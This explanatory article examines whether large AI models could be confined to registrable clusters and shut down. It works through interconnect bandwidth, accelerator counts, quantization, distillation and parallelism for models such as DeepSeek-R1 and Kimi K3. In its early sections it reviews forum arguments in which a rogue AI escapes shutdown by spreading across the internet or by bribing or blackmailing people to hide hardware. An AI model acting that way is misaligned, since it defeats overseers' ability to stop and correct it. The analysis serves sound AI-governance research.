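# Interconnect bandwidth, where large AI models can run, and whether they can be shut down

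## The claim, and how a large model runs on many chips

A large language model consists of learned numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, which is more than one chip can store. Operators therefore split these models across several accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The chips exchange intermediate results for every piece of text the model generates. The links between them are called the interconnect, and the fastest links only connect chips within a single server or rack.

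Some people conclude from this that if a large model can run only where very fast links exist, governments can know every place where a dangerous model might be, and the owner of the place can switch it off. Whether that is true for a given model depends on its size, the site, and who has a copy of the weights.

### The 2023 argument and its replies

The plainest version of the argument is in a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk. The thread is under Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter issue of 21 December 2023, *AI #43: Functional Discoveries*. Mowshowitz was reviewing OpenAI's proposals for governing AI agents, and repeated a remark that the off-switch problem is "way trickier than people think". One commenter asked what makes it difficult now.

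This commenter argued that a model is an application on a physical server, which people can shut down. The server's owner can close the session, power down the hardware through a web page or the server's management interface, or walk into the building and pull the circuit breakers. The final option the commenter listed was bombing the data centre. The commenter also argued that the model could not escape to ordinary computers. Machines that share a model must send each other its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of one). The commenter held that activations are too bulky for ordinary networks, so a leading model could run only on a cluster with very fast links. Governments could register all such clusters. If investigators traced an attack to particular racks, they could identify the model and have every other data centre refuse to run it. The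 commenter acknowledged that this would require international coordination, and added that shutting a model down also means withdrawing any authority people have given it, even if a copy survives somewhere.

One commenter in the thread estimates that running GPT-4 takes about 128 H100s, NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU at the time. They estimate perhaps 1,000 for a human-level system and anywhere from 2,000 to 100,000 for a superhuman one. The commenter does not explain how they reached these numbers, and OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size. With 80 GB of memory each, 128 H100s hold about 10 terabytes (TB).

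A second commenter accepted much of this for now but doubted that it would last. They could already run a model near the level of GPT-3.5 on an expensive laptop, slowly and in compressed form. They guessed that a dangerous system would need between 100 and 100,000 GPUs. They thought it feasible to track sites with 1,000 or more, but harder at 100, and ten would fit unnoticed in a room of almost any building. Better chips and algorithms both reduce the number needed. A rogue system might also dupe, bribe or blackmail people into hiding the hardware. The commenter took smuggling around the US controls on chip exports to China as a sign that any register would miss some chips.

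Someone else objected that a sensible rogue system would spread itself across the internet. The first commenter answered that home connections upload far too slowly for that. Research on training models across distant sites did not solve this, since each site in that research holds a complete model. The commenter conceded that if computing keeps halving in price every two and a half years, home machines could become a problem in about 25 years.

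So the two sides disagreed mostly about timing. Hardware memory, at least, has grown quickly. NVIDIA lists 20.7 TB of accelerator memory for its current Vera Rubin NVL72, a single rack of 72 GPUs, twice as much as the 128 chips in the thread held.

### Four premises

The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. The model needs many accelerators.
2. Those accelerators need very fast links between them.
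3. Few sites have such links, and authorities can find out which.
4. The owners of those sites can stop the model, and will.

The argument fails from the start for a model that fits in one server, because a register of large clusters would not list that server. If machines on an ordinary network can share a model at a tolerable speed, the register would not list them either. The fourth premise is mostly about institutions. Cutting the power at a site stops the copies running there but does not affect a copy of the weights that somebody has taken elsewhere.

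The word "run" is also vague. A company that serves thousands of customers at 50 tokens a second needs far more hardware than one person who will wait a minute for a paragraph. The thread uses the phrase "usable speed" without specifying a speed. The first three premises can be true for one speed and number of users and false for another, so anyone who applies the claim to a real model has to choose both first.

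### How a model writes one token

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good example because its design is public. It has the same architecture as the earlier DeepSeek-V3, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes that model's engineering in detail. R1 has 671 billion weights, arranged in 61 layers.

Text enters as tokens, and the model turns each token into a list of about 7,000 numbers, called its activations. The list passes through the layers in order. Each layer first performs attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then multiplies the result by large tables of weights. In most of DeepSeek's layers, those tables form 256 separate sub-networks, called experts, plus one that every token uses. The model selects eight of the 256 for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts, and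 because of it each token uses only 37 billion of the 671 billion weights. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

Without stored results, a model would have to process the whole text again for each new token. Models avoid this by keeping a KV cache, which stores the results for every token so far that attention will need later. With the cache, the work has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token per pass, reading from the cache and adding to it.

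The two phases strain the hardware differently. In prefill, an accelerator fetches a block of weights from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic is the limit. In decode, it must fetch the weights again for every single token of an answer, and the arithmetic units mostly wait. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, puts numbers on the gap: on Google's TPU v5e, arithmetic becomes the limit only when about 240 tokens share each fetch. Operators therefore process many conversations side by side. The chapter gives a lower bound on the time for one decode step:

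time per step ≥ (size of the weights + number of conversations × KV cache of each) ÷ total memory bandwidth

It works this through for Llama 2-13B, a 13-billion-weight model from Meta, on eight TPUs with 8,192 tokens in each conversation. One conversation could run at about 200 tokens a second. Sixteen at once could reach 788 in total, or 49 each, but they would fill the memory. The weights take 26 GB however many conversations are running, and each conversation adds 6.7 GB of cache. DeepSeek's engineers made their model's cache much smaller. Zhao and colleagues report 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 GB, compared with 52 GB for the Meta model.

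The weights are the larger obstacle. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up 671 GB at one byte each. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 288 GB, so neither can hold the model alone. Using only a few experts per token reduces arithmetic and memory traffic but not storage, because any of the experts may be needed for the next token.

An operator can divide the model in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across accelerators, which must add up their partial results before the next layer can begin. Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a block of consecutive layers, so activations cross a link only between blocks. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different accelerators and sends each token to the experts it needs. These methods differ greatly in how much traffic they create, which is why APX AI, a site with courses on running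 models, recommends tensor parallelism inside a server and pipeline parallelism between servers.

The first premise does not apply if most of the weights sit in a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than an accelerator's but slower, so the model runs more slowly. Zhao and colleagues note that the program KTransformers runs the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer GPU. That is fast enough for one patient user but far too slow for a public service.

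### Bandwidth and latency

Two quantities describe a link. Bandwidth is the amount of data it carries per second. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however small the message. To a first approximation,

time for a message = latency + size of the message ÷ bandwidth

so a wider link speeds up large messages and does almost nothing for small ones.

This matters because decode produces small messages. At two bytes each, DeepSeek's 7,000 activations come to 14 KB per token. Activations also take little storage, though the 2023 thread called them large. For Llama 2-13B, a prompt of 8,000 tokens produces a set of about 80 MB, compared with 26 GB of weights. The difficulty is that accelerators must exchange activations at every layer, for every token. Even then, the delay in starting each exchange often takes longer than moving the data. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of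 language models*, adding up partial results across the eight GPUs of an H100 server takes at least 30 microseconds (µs), even when the message is a single byte. Bandwidth becomes the main limit only above roughly 10 MB per exchange, and Epoch sees no reason to let exchanges grow that large when the aim is to generate text quickly.

Zhao and colleagues appear to reach the opposite result, that bandwidth limits DeepSeek's speed, but their case involves more data and, in one version, a slower link. Each accelerator handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each token to nine experts and back, moving about 6 MB in all. Over a 400-gigabit network, that takes 121 µs per layer, far more than the network's delay of a few microseconds, and the maximum speed is 67 tokens a second with two batches of tokens taking turns. Over the links inside an NVIDIA GB200 rack, the same transfer takes under 7 µs, and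 the maximum rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. Both maximums are theoretical, and the second is probably more optimistic because the delays they leave out are no longer small at that speed. The model can run over either link, but it runs more slowly over the 400-gigabit network.

The table below compares links by what they carry in one direction. Manufacturers quote NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, in bytes per second and add both directions together, but they quote network cards in bits per second and count one direction. Published specifications also change. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gave 3.6 TB/s per GPU for the new NVLink, but NVIDIA's own page now gives 3 TB/s, or 1.5 each way. For the network between racks, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 1.6 terabits per second per GPU. The home figures come from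 *Internet Speeds USA vs the World*, a page by the internet provider Ezee Fiber that quotes Speedtest's US medians for February 2026, and from SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026*, which covers desktop connections in many countries. Entries in the delay column that say only "microseconds" are orders of magnitude, not measurements.

| Link | What it connects | GB per second, one direction | Delay | Source |
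|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 (Vera Rubin, 2026) | 72 GPUs in a rack | 1,500 per GPU | microseconds | NVIDIA |
| NVLink 5 (GB300, previous generation) | 72 GPUs in a rack | 900 per GPU | microseconds | StorageReview |
| NVLink in an H800 server (DeepSeek's) | 8 GPUs in a server | 200 per GPU | 3.3 µs | Zhao and colleagues |
| ConnectX-9 network card (2026) | racks in a data centre | 200 per GPU | microseconds | Tom's Hardware |
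| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | parts of one server | 64 | microseconds | Zhao and colleagues |
| 400-gigabit InfiniBand | servers in a data centre | 50 | 2.8–3.7 µs | Zhao and colleagues |
| PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | parts of an older server or PC | 25 in practice | microseconds | APX AI |
| 100-gigabit Ethernet | servers | 12.5 | microseconds | APX AI |
| Home internet, US median | homes | 0.039 down, 0.007 up | 13 ms | Ezee Fiber |
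| Home internet, many countries | homes | 0.012 down, 0.005 up | 35 ms | SpeedOf.Me |

Even the fastest link in the table is much slower than an accelerator's own memory, which delivers 19,200 GB a second on a Rubin GPU. The current NVLink has about 200,000 times the bandwidth of a US home's upload connection. The home connection's delay is about 4,000 times as long, assuming the current NVLink's delay is close to the older version's 3.3 µs.

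Uploading DeepSeek's 14 KB of activations for one token from that home would take about 2 milliseconds, less than the connection's latency. A prompt of 4,096 tokens produces 57 MB, which would take eight seconds to send. The thread's objection to home connections is therefore strongest when the model is reading a long prompt. When the model is writing, the strength of the objection depends heavily on how many times per token the machines have to wait for one another.

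## Counting the accelerators a model needs, before and after compression

The number of accelerators a model needs depends mostly on memory, and a rough answer takes one division:

number of accelerators ≥ (number of weights × bytes per weight + KV cache + working space) ÷ memory per accelerator

Working space means the buffers for activations and for messages between chips. When few people use a model, the weights take most of the memory, so starting with the weights alone is easiest.

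DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take 1,342 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, 671 GB at 8 bits, and 336 GB at 4 bits. DeepSeek released them at 8 bits. The table lists these sizes divided by the memory of three classes of NVIDIA accelerator, rounded up.

| DeepSeek-R1, weights only | GB | H100 (80 GB) | B200 (180 GB) | B300 or Rubin (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,342 | 17 | 8 | 5 |
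| 8 bits | 671 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 bits | 336 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Operators usually buy accelerators in servers of eight, so in practice the counts rise in steps of eight. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, 31 GB too little for the 8-bit version, so the operator needs a second server or a smaller file. Eight B200s could hold even the 16-bit version.

These are minimums for loading the model. In *Model Parallelism*, the hosting company Baseten does the same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.1, which also has 671 billion weights. Four B200s could in theory load it, but Baseten recommends eight for a public service because the KV cache often takes 80 percent or more of the memory left after the weights. One person needs much less cache. Four B200s have 49 GB left after loading the weights, and a 100,000-token conversation with this model takes about 7 GB of cache, so seven would fit on paper. Working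 space reduces that number, though probably not to zero.

### Memory for many users

The cache grows in proportion to the number and length of conversations. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, notes that large services reserve most of their accelerator memory for it. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10,000-token conversation open with DeepSeek-R1. At 70 KB per token, the cache takes up about 700 GB, more than the 8-bit weights. Holding both the weights and the cache takes 18 H100s, compared with 9 for the weights alone. With 288 GB accelerators, the number needed rises from three to five.

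The number of accelerators depends heavily on the model's design. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has fewer weights than R1, but its larger cache would take over 5 TB for the same 1,000 conversations. At 8 bits, the whole service would need about 70 H100s. DeepSeek's cache is small because the model stores one compressed vector per token in each layer instead of the much larger vectors that attention normally keeps, as *LIMINAL* (2025) explains.

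So R1 at 8 bits needs nine H100s for one user and eighteen for a modest service. The lower number is the relevant one for judging whether a model could run somewhere unnoticed.

### The speed limit set by memory

For one user, the earlier bound on the time for a decode step becomes a limit on speed, in which only the weights that the token uses count:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

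R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, or 37 GB at 8 bits. A Rubin GPU's memory delivers 19,200 GB a second, so memory bandwidth limits R1 to about 520 tokens a second per GPU. Three GPUs that share the work of every layer could in principle reach three times that rate, reduced by the time they spend exchanging results. If R1 used all its weights for every token, the limit would be 29 tokens a second per GPU.

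A mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of memory but reads little of it per token, so it suits ordinary computers, which have plenty of slow memory. Zhao and colleagues report that PCs with suitable chips run the earlier DeepSeek-V2 (236 billion weights, 21 billion active per token) at nearly 20 tokens a second, while models that use all of their 70 billion weights for each token typically run at fewer than ten.

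The advantage shrinks when many people share the hardware, because different tokens need different experts. If the model routed each token to 8 of the 256 experts at random, a batch of 32 tokens would use 64 percent of the experts in a layer, and a batch of 100 would use 96 percent. The accelerators would then read nearly the whole model at each step, although each read would serve all the users.

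Long conversations lower the limit a little because the GPU must also read the cache. With 100,000 tokens of context, R1's limit falls from 520 to about 440 tokens a second per Rubin GPU. Other techniques raise the limit. DeepSeek added a small module to V3 that predicts further tokens, which the full model then checks together, so one pass over the weights can produce more than one token.

### Quantization

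Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits a weight can take only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and keeps a scale factor for each group. Halving the bits halves the memory and roughly doubles the speed limit. It also halves the time needed to copy the file. (Operators can compress the messages between machines as well, which is a separate technique.)

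The most direct evidence on R1 comes from *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the telecoms company China Unicom. The team compared compressed versions of R1 and V3 with the 8-bit originals on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The table gives the relative fall in the weighted average score. V3-0324 is DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3. The team's own percentages for V3-0324 are higher, apparently because they use the unweighted average. A dash means the team did not test that combination.

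| Version | Average bits per weight | Weights, GB | R1 | V3 | V3-0324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.82 | 405 | 0.68% | none | 0.82% |
| Standard 3-bit | 3.81 | 320 | 1.80% | 0.52% | 1.41% |
| Mixed 3-bit | 3.59 | 302 | 0.34% | none | 0.25% |
| Standard 2-bit | 2.91 | 245 | – | 8.91% | 11.41% |
| Mixed 2-bit | 2.70 | 228 | 0.94% | – | – |

The "4-bit" file is a fifth larger than simple division gives, because its makers keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The mixed versions take this further. In their own 3-bit version, Zhao, Shen and colleagues gave extra bits to the tables of weights where earlier research had found a few unusually important values. This version performed better than the standard 3-bit version, even though it was smaller.

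How the bits are distributed seems to matter more than the average number of bits. The mixed 2-bit version of R1 lost under 1 percent, while the standard 2-bit version of V3-0324 fell from 58 to 31 on AIME, a competition mathematics exam. The team tested the two methods on different models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The small differences in the table may also be noise, because AIME has only 30 questions and R1's scores on it varied by three to six points between runs.

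At 228 GB, the mixed 2-bit version would fit on one Rubin GPU with about 60 GB left for everything else, and its measured loss is small. The model needed two H100 servers when it was released in January 2025.

A memory estimate based on a developer's best figures can be much too low for a particular setup. In the same paper, the 4-bit version with room for a 32,000-token context took up 89 percent of the memory of eight 80 GB GPUs. That included about 200 GB beyond the weights and the 2.3 GB that DeepSeek's figure gives for a cache of that length, probably because the software stored the cache uncompressed.

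More recent results for 4 bits look similar. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean and English model, reports an average of 78.19 across eleven tasks at 4 bits, against 78.95 at 8 bits. The file shrank by 276 GB, to 57 percent of its former size. Scores fell most on the two arithmetic-heavy tests, by about 2.5 points each. The 4-bit model could still find a planted fact in a text of 512,000 tokens. For a 375-billion-weight model, *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a loss of 0.74 points on three benchmarks, which it attributes to rounding the activations. The loss disappeared with 4-bit weights and more precise activations. The developers still released the version with 4-bit activations, because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do their fastest arithmetic only when both weights and activations are at 4 bits.

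Small models lose more when compressed. In the same family, the 7-billion-weight model lost 2.1 points at 4 bits, the 3.7-billion model lost 6.9, and the 0.9-billion model lost 5.3. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), which covers smaller models trained on R1's output, concludes that 4-bit weights are nearly lossless and 3-bit weights are risky, meaning a loss of 3 percent or more. This is less favourable than the China Unicom results, perhaps because the paper's models are smaller, and perhaps because China Unicom's "3-bit" files average 3.6 to 3.8 bits.

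An assessor can therefore assume that a very large model will lose almost no performance at 4 bits. Below 4 bits, the loss depends on the compression method, and someone has to test the particular compressed model. The benchmarks in these studies are mostly short questions with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about tasks that take a model hours, where small errors could add up.

### Pruning, distillation and offloading

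Pruning deletes weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a natural approach is to delete whole experts, starting with those the model rarely uses. Nearly all of R1's weights are in its experts, so deleting half of them would roughly halve the memory. The model would not generate text faster for one user, because each token would still use eight experts per layer. The damage depends on what the deleted experts did. A pruned model might keep its programming ability but lose some of its Chinese, for example, so the assessor has to test the ability that matters rather than rely on an average score.

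Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DeepSeek used 800,000 training examples from R1 to train several existing models from the Qwen and Llama families, including a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen. That model has about a twentieth as many weights as R1. At 16 bits it takes 64 GB and fits on one H100. Zhao, Shen and colleagues ran both on the same tests:

| Benchmark | R1, 8 bits (671 billion) | Distilled Qwen, 16 bits (32 billion) |
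|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.5 | 69.6 |
| MATH 500 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 69.6 | 61.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.0 | 82.2 |
| Weighted average | 85.8 | 79.9 |

The distilled model lost six points on average, far more than R1 lost at 4 bits, but it also shrank far more. Quantizing it to 4 bits as well caused no measurable further loss and made it small enough to run on a good gaming GPU. Distillation of this kind needs only the larger model's output, so part of that model's ability can be copied into another model even if the developer keeps the weights secure. Because the result is a different model, testing the original reveals little about which abilities it picked up.

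Offloading leaves the weights unchanged and keeps most of them in the server's ordinary memory or on disk. This slows the model down but doesn't reduce its accuracy. For example, the $10,000 server that runs DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second uses offloading. If the weights are stored at 4 bits, the server reads about 18.5 GB of them for each token, or around 370 GB a second. That is about a fiftieth of a Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth, but a server with many memory channels can reach it.

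If the server had to send those 18.5 GB to the GPU for every token, over a PCIe 5.0 connection at 64 GB a second, it could write at most about 3.5 tokens a second. Offloading programs avoid this by having the CPU do the arithmetic for the experts whose weights are in its memory. A solid-state drive on four PCIe 5.0 lanes can deliver at most 16 GB a second, so a server that read the weights from the drive for every token would write less than one token a second. That is too slow for conversation but might be acceptable for a job that runs overnight.

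### The largest models of late 2026

R1 is now a medium-sized model. The largest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download, is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The count here uses its July predecessor, Kimi K3, because it is better documented. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token.

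Two other open models are somewhat smaller. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, according to the Chinese news article *DeepSeek下一波大模型被指即将问世* (凤凰网, 2026). The French company Mistral published the weights of its one-trillion-weight Mistral Large 4 in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). That model has 49 billion active weights, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

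| Weights only | GB | 80 GB each | 180 GB each | 288 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits | 1,000 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits | 500 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits | 800 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 at 16 bits | 5,560 | 70 | 31 | 20 |
| Kimi K3 as released | 1,560 | 20 | 9 | 6 |

The 16-bit row for K3 is only for comparison. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, uses that size to estimate that storing the model takes 70-odd 80 GB GPUs. But Moonshot used the later stages of training to adapt K3 to 4-bit weights and released it in that form, so its published scores already include any loss from compression. An assessor who divided the released file's size by four would count the same compression twice. Further savings would require going below 4 bits, where the evidence is more mixed.

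A user's post on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, gives the released file's size as 1.56 TB and describes eight B300s as basically the minimum NVIDIA setup. Eight B200s have too little memory, so that generation needs 16. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving the model to the public, which is at least eight times the B300 minimum for running it.

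K3's cache is small for a model of its size. SemiAnalysis lists a configuration with 93 layers, only 24 of which keep a record that grows with every token. If those layers store vectors the same size as DeepSeek's, the cache takes about 28 KB per token, less than half of R1's, or about 28 GB for a conversation of a million tokens.

Speed is a bigger problem. Only the experts that K3 chooses among are stored at 4 bits, while attention and several other parts stay at 16 bits. The file size implies that these 16-bit parts hold about 56 billion weights, and nearly every token uses all of them. Including the chosen experts, K3 reads roughly 137 GB per token, nearly four times as much as R1 at 8 bits. Each Rubin GPU's worth of bandwidth can therefore give one user at most about 140 tokens a second. If all the weights were in ordinary memory at 370 GB a second, the limit would be under three tokens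 a second.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. In an article about a rumoured DeepSeek release, 凤凰网 guesses that a model needs around 3 trillion weights to compete with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot AI concedes in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trails the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Those models may be larger, but better training could also explain the difference.

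One Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of accelerator memory, enough for about 41 trillion weights at 4 bits, or almost 15 times as many as K3 has. Unless closed models are larger than that, a single rack can hold any one of them. The first premise, that a leading model needs many accelerators, is therefore true of H100s but much less true of the hardware companies are installing now.

### How long until a frontier model's ability fits on small hardware

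The counts so far are for a fixed model. Over time, developers also get the same ability out of fewer weights, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a very large model may later appear in one that doesn't need a cluster.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that a single consumer GPU can run models that match the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its central estimate is seven months, for models of up to 40 billion weights on an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU then priced under $2,500. These figures come from a copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* includes the same finding. Epoch cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

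Figures from 2026 suggest that the caution is justified. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In September, the best open model of any size was three points behind the leading model, the best that ran on one server was ten points behind, and the best that ran on one GPU was 23 points behind. Mozilla's one-server category therefore probably leaves out K3, although K3 fits on a server of eight B300s. If the category included such servers, the one-server gap would be close to the three-point gap for open models of any size.

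That gap is a few months. Mozilla cites Epoch AI's average of four months and gets 4.4 months from its own analysis of how long a task models can complete. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Open source*, Hugging Face's autumn report puts the gap at two to five months. The evidence for phones is more limited. In *gemma 4 vs gpt 4o*, the investor Tunguz argues that a phone-sized Google model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o after 23 months, but the size comparison relies on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

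Averages like these can hide large differences between abilities. On a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Mozilla lists 89 percent for Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A regulator who wants to know when a model with a particular dangerous ability will fit on one server would have to measure that ability, because the overall lag could be much too long or too short.

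## Calculating how much data the accelerators must exchange

How much data the accelerators exchange depends mostly on how the operator splits the model. When DeepSeek-R1 runs on two servers, the link between them may carry 14 KB or several megabytes per token, depending on the method. The second premise, that the chips need very fast links, can therefore hold for only some ways of running a model.

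SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528* lists the published configuration of the model's May 2025 update, which confirms the 61 layers and gives the exact number of activations per token as 7,168, or 14,336 bytes at 16 bits each. The calculations below use these figures and cover only communication time. Arithmetic and reading the weights add time, except where the software does them during data transfers.

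### Tensor parallelism

In tensor parallelism, all the chips work on the same token at once. With eight chips, one layer works like this:

1. Every chip starts with the token's full list of 7,168 activations.
2. Each chip does an eighth of the attention arithmetic. This produces another 7,168 numbers, but each is only part of a sum.
3. The chips add up their eight lists, and every chip receives the total. This exchange is an all-reduce.
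4. Each chip applies its eighth of the layer's other weights to the total and again gets partial sums.
5. A second all-reduce adds these up, and the next layer can start.

R1 therefore needs 122 all-reduces per token. They cannot run side by side, because each one depends on the result of the one before.

A common way to do an all-reduce is to treat the chips as a ring. The software cuts the list into eight pieces, which travel around the ring. Each chip adds its own numbers to the piece it receives, until every chip holds the finished total for one piece. The finished pieces then go around again so that every chip gets all of them. Each chip sends seven pieces in each round, or 14 altogether. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), which describes a simulator for inference, estimates the time as

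time per all-reduce = startup delay + 2 × (P − 1) ÷ P × S ÷ bandwidth

where P is the number of chips and S is the size of the list in bytes. With eight chips, the factor in front of S is 1.75. Each chip sends about 25 KB per all-reduce, which comes to 3.06 MB per token.

The table applies this to three links: the NVLink of an H100 (450 GB/s each way), a 400-gigabit data-centre network (50 GB/s), and a 1 Gbit/s connection between distant sites. The NVLink figure is half of the 900 GB/s that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for both directions together. In each cell, the first number is the time to transfer the data and the second is the combined startup delay of the 122 all-reduces.

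| Work | Each chip sends | 450 GB/s, 10 µs delay | 50 GB/s, 50 µs delay | 1 Gbit/s, 20 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token for one user | 3.06 MB | 0.007 + 1.2 ms | 0.06 + 6.1 ms | 0.02 + 2.4 s |
| One token for each of 256 users | 784 MB | 1.7 + 1.2 ms | 16 + 6.1 ms | 6.3 + 2.4 s |
| A prompt of 10,000 tokens | 30.6 GB | 68 + 1.2 ms | 612 + 6.1 ms | 245 + 2.4 s |

For one user, delay accounts for about 99 percent of the time on all three links, so ten times the bandwidth would change almost nothing. For the long prompt, 98 percent or more is transfer time. The two are equal when the number of tokens the chips process together is

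tokens = startup delay × bandwidth ÷ (1.75 × 14,336 bytes)

which gives about 180 tokens for the first link and 100 for each of the others. Epoch AI puts the point at which bandwidth takes over higher, at batches of 500 or more, because of its longer startup delay of 30 µs.

That delay depends on software as well as hardware. At 30 µs, R1's 122 all-reduces would take 3.7 ms, which would limit one user to about 270 tokens a second. *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on eight H200 GPUs with highly optimised software. These work out at about 7 µs per all-reduce, so the table's 10 µs is realistic for a good setup.

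The 20 ms column is optimistic because it counts only one delay per all-reduce. In a ring of eight chips, 14 messages must be sent one after another, each taking 20 ms, so one token would take 34 seconds. Each chip can instead send the whole list directly to all the others, which involves only one delay but four times as much data.

Gigabit Ethernet inside one room has a delay far below 20 ms. As an illustrative estimate, if an all-reduce had a startup delay of 0.2 ms, R1's communication would take about 49 ms per token, or 20 tokens a second for one user. *Profiling-Driven Adaptive Distributed Transformer Inference on Embedded Edge Deployment* (2026) cites related earlier work in which six small devices using tensor parallelism needed at least 1 Gbit/s to be faster than one device alone.

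DeepSeek-V3's extra prediction module also reduces the number of waits per token. Zhao and colleagues report that the module predicts the second token correctly 80 to 90 percent of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

Adding chips does not by itself reduce the traffic each one must handle. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in PaLM, a model of 540 billion weights that Google researchers split across 64 TPUs. More chips shorten the time for arithmetic and for reading weights, but communication takes roughly as long as before and becomes the bottleneck. The researchers therefore split each table of weights along both its rows and its columns, which makes traffic per chip fall with the square root of the number of chips. This method produces the same traffic as the simpler split at 16 chips and half as much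 at 64. PaLM reached 29 ms per token, or about 34 tokens a second.

### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each chip or server with its block of layers is called a stage. The first stage runs the token through its layers and sends the activations to the second, and so on. The last stage picks the next token, which is only a few bytes, and sends it back to the first.

For R1, 14 KB per token crosses each boundary between stages. Eight stages have seven boundaries, so the whole chain moves about 100 KB per token, whereas in tensor parallelism every chip sends 3.06 MB. The popular program vLLM sends two lists per token for models built like Llama, which doubles the amount crossing each boundary (Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*).

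The seven waits total 0.35 ms at 50 µs each and 0.14 seconds at 20 ms each. A prompt of 10,000 tokens sends 143 MB across each boundary. Each transfer takes 3 ms at 50 GB/s and 1.1 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. Tensor parallelism needs about four minutes for the same prompt at 1 Gbit/s. Stages can also work on a long prompt at the same time by passing it along in chunks.

The drawback is idle chips. With one user and eight stages, only one stage is working at any moment. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, give the idle share as

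idle share = (P − 1) ÷ (W + P − 1)

where P is the number of stages and W is the number of pieces of work that enter the pipeline one after another. With eight stages, the idle share is 88 percent for one piece of work, 47 percent for eight and 10 percent for 64. A public service with many users can keep the stages busy.

A pipeline also doesn't speed up a single answer. Its stages read their weights one after another, so the total reading time is the same as for one chip with enough memory to hold the whole model. At an H100's 3.3 TB a second, R1 at 8 bits takes 11 ms per token either way. With tensor parallelism, eight H100s read their shares at the same time and finish in 1.4 ms, not counting communication time.

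Splitting the users into smaller groups to fill the pipeline has limited benefit. In *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2026) timed a multiplication from the decode phase of a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Halving the number of tokens shortened it from 0.614 to 0.574 ms, while halving the weights, as tensor parallelism does, shortened it to 0.359 ms. Epoch AI says the only practical reason to use a pipeline is to fit a large model into memory, and considers pipelines generally inefficient on H100s above about 42 tokens a second per user.

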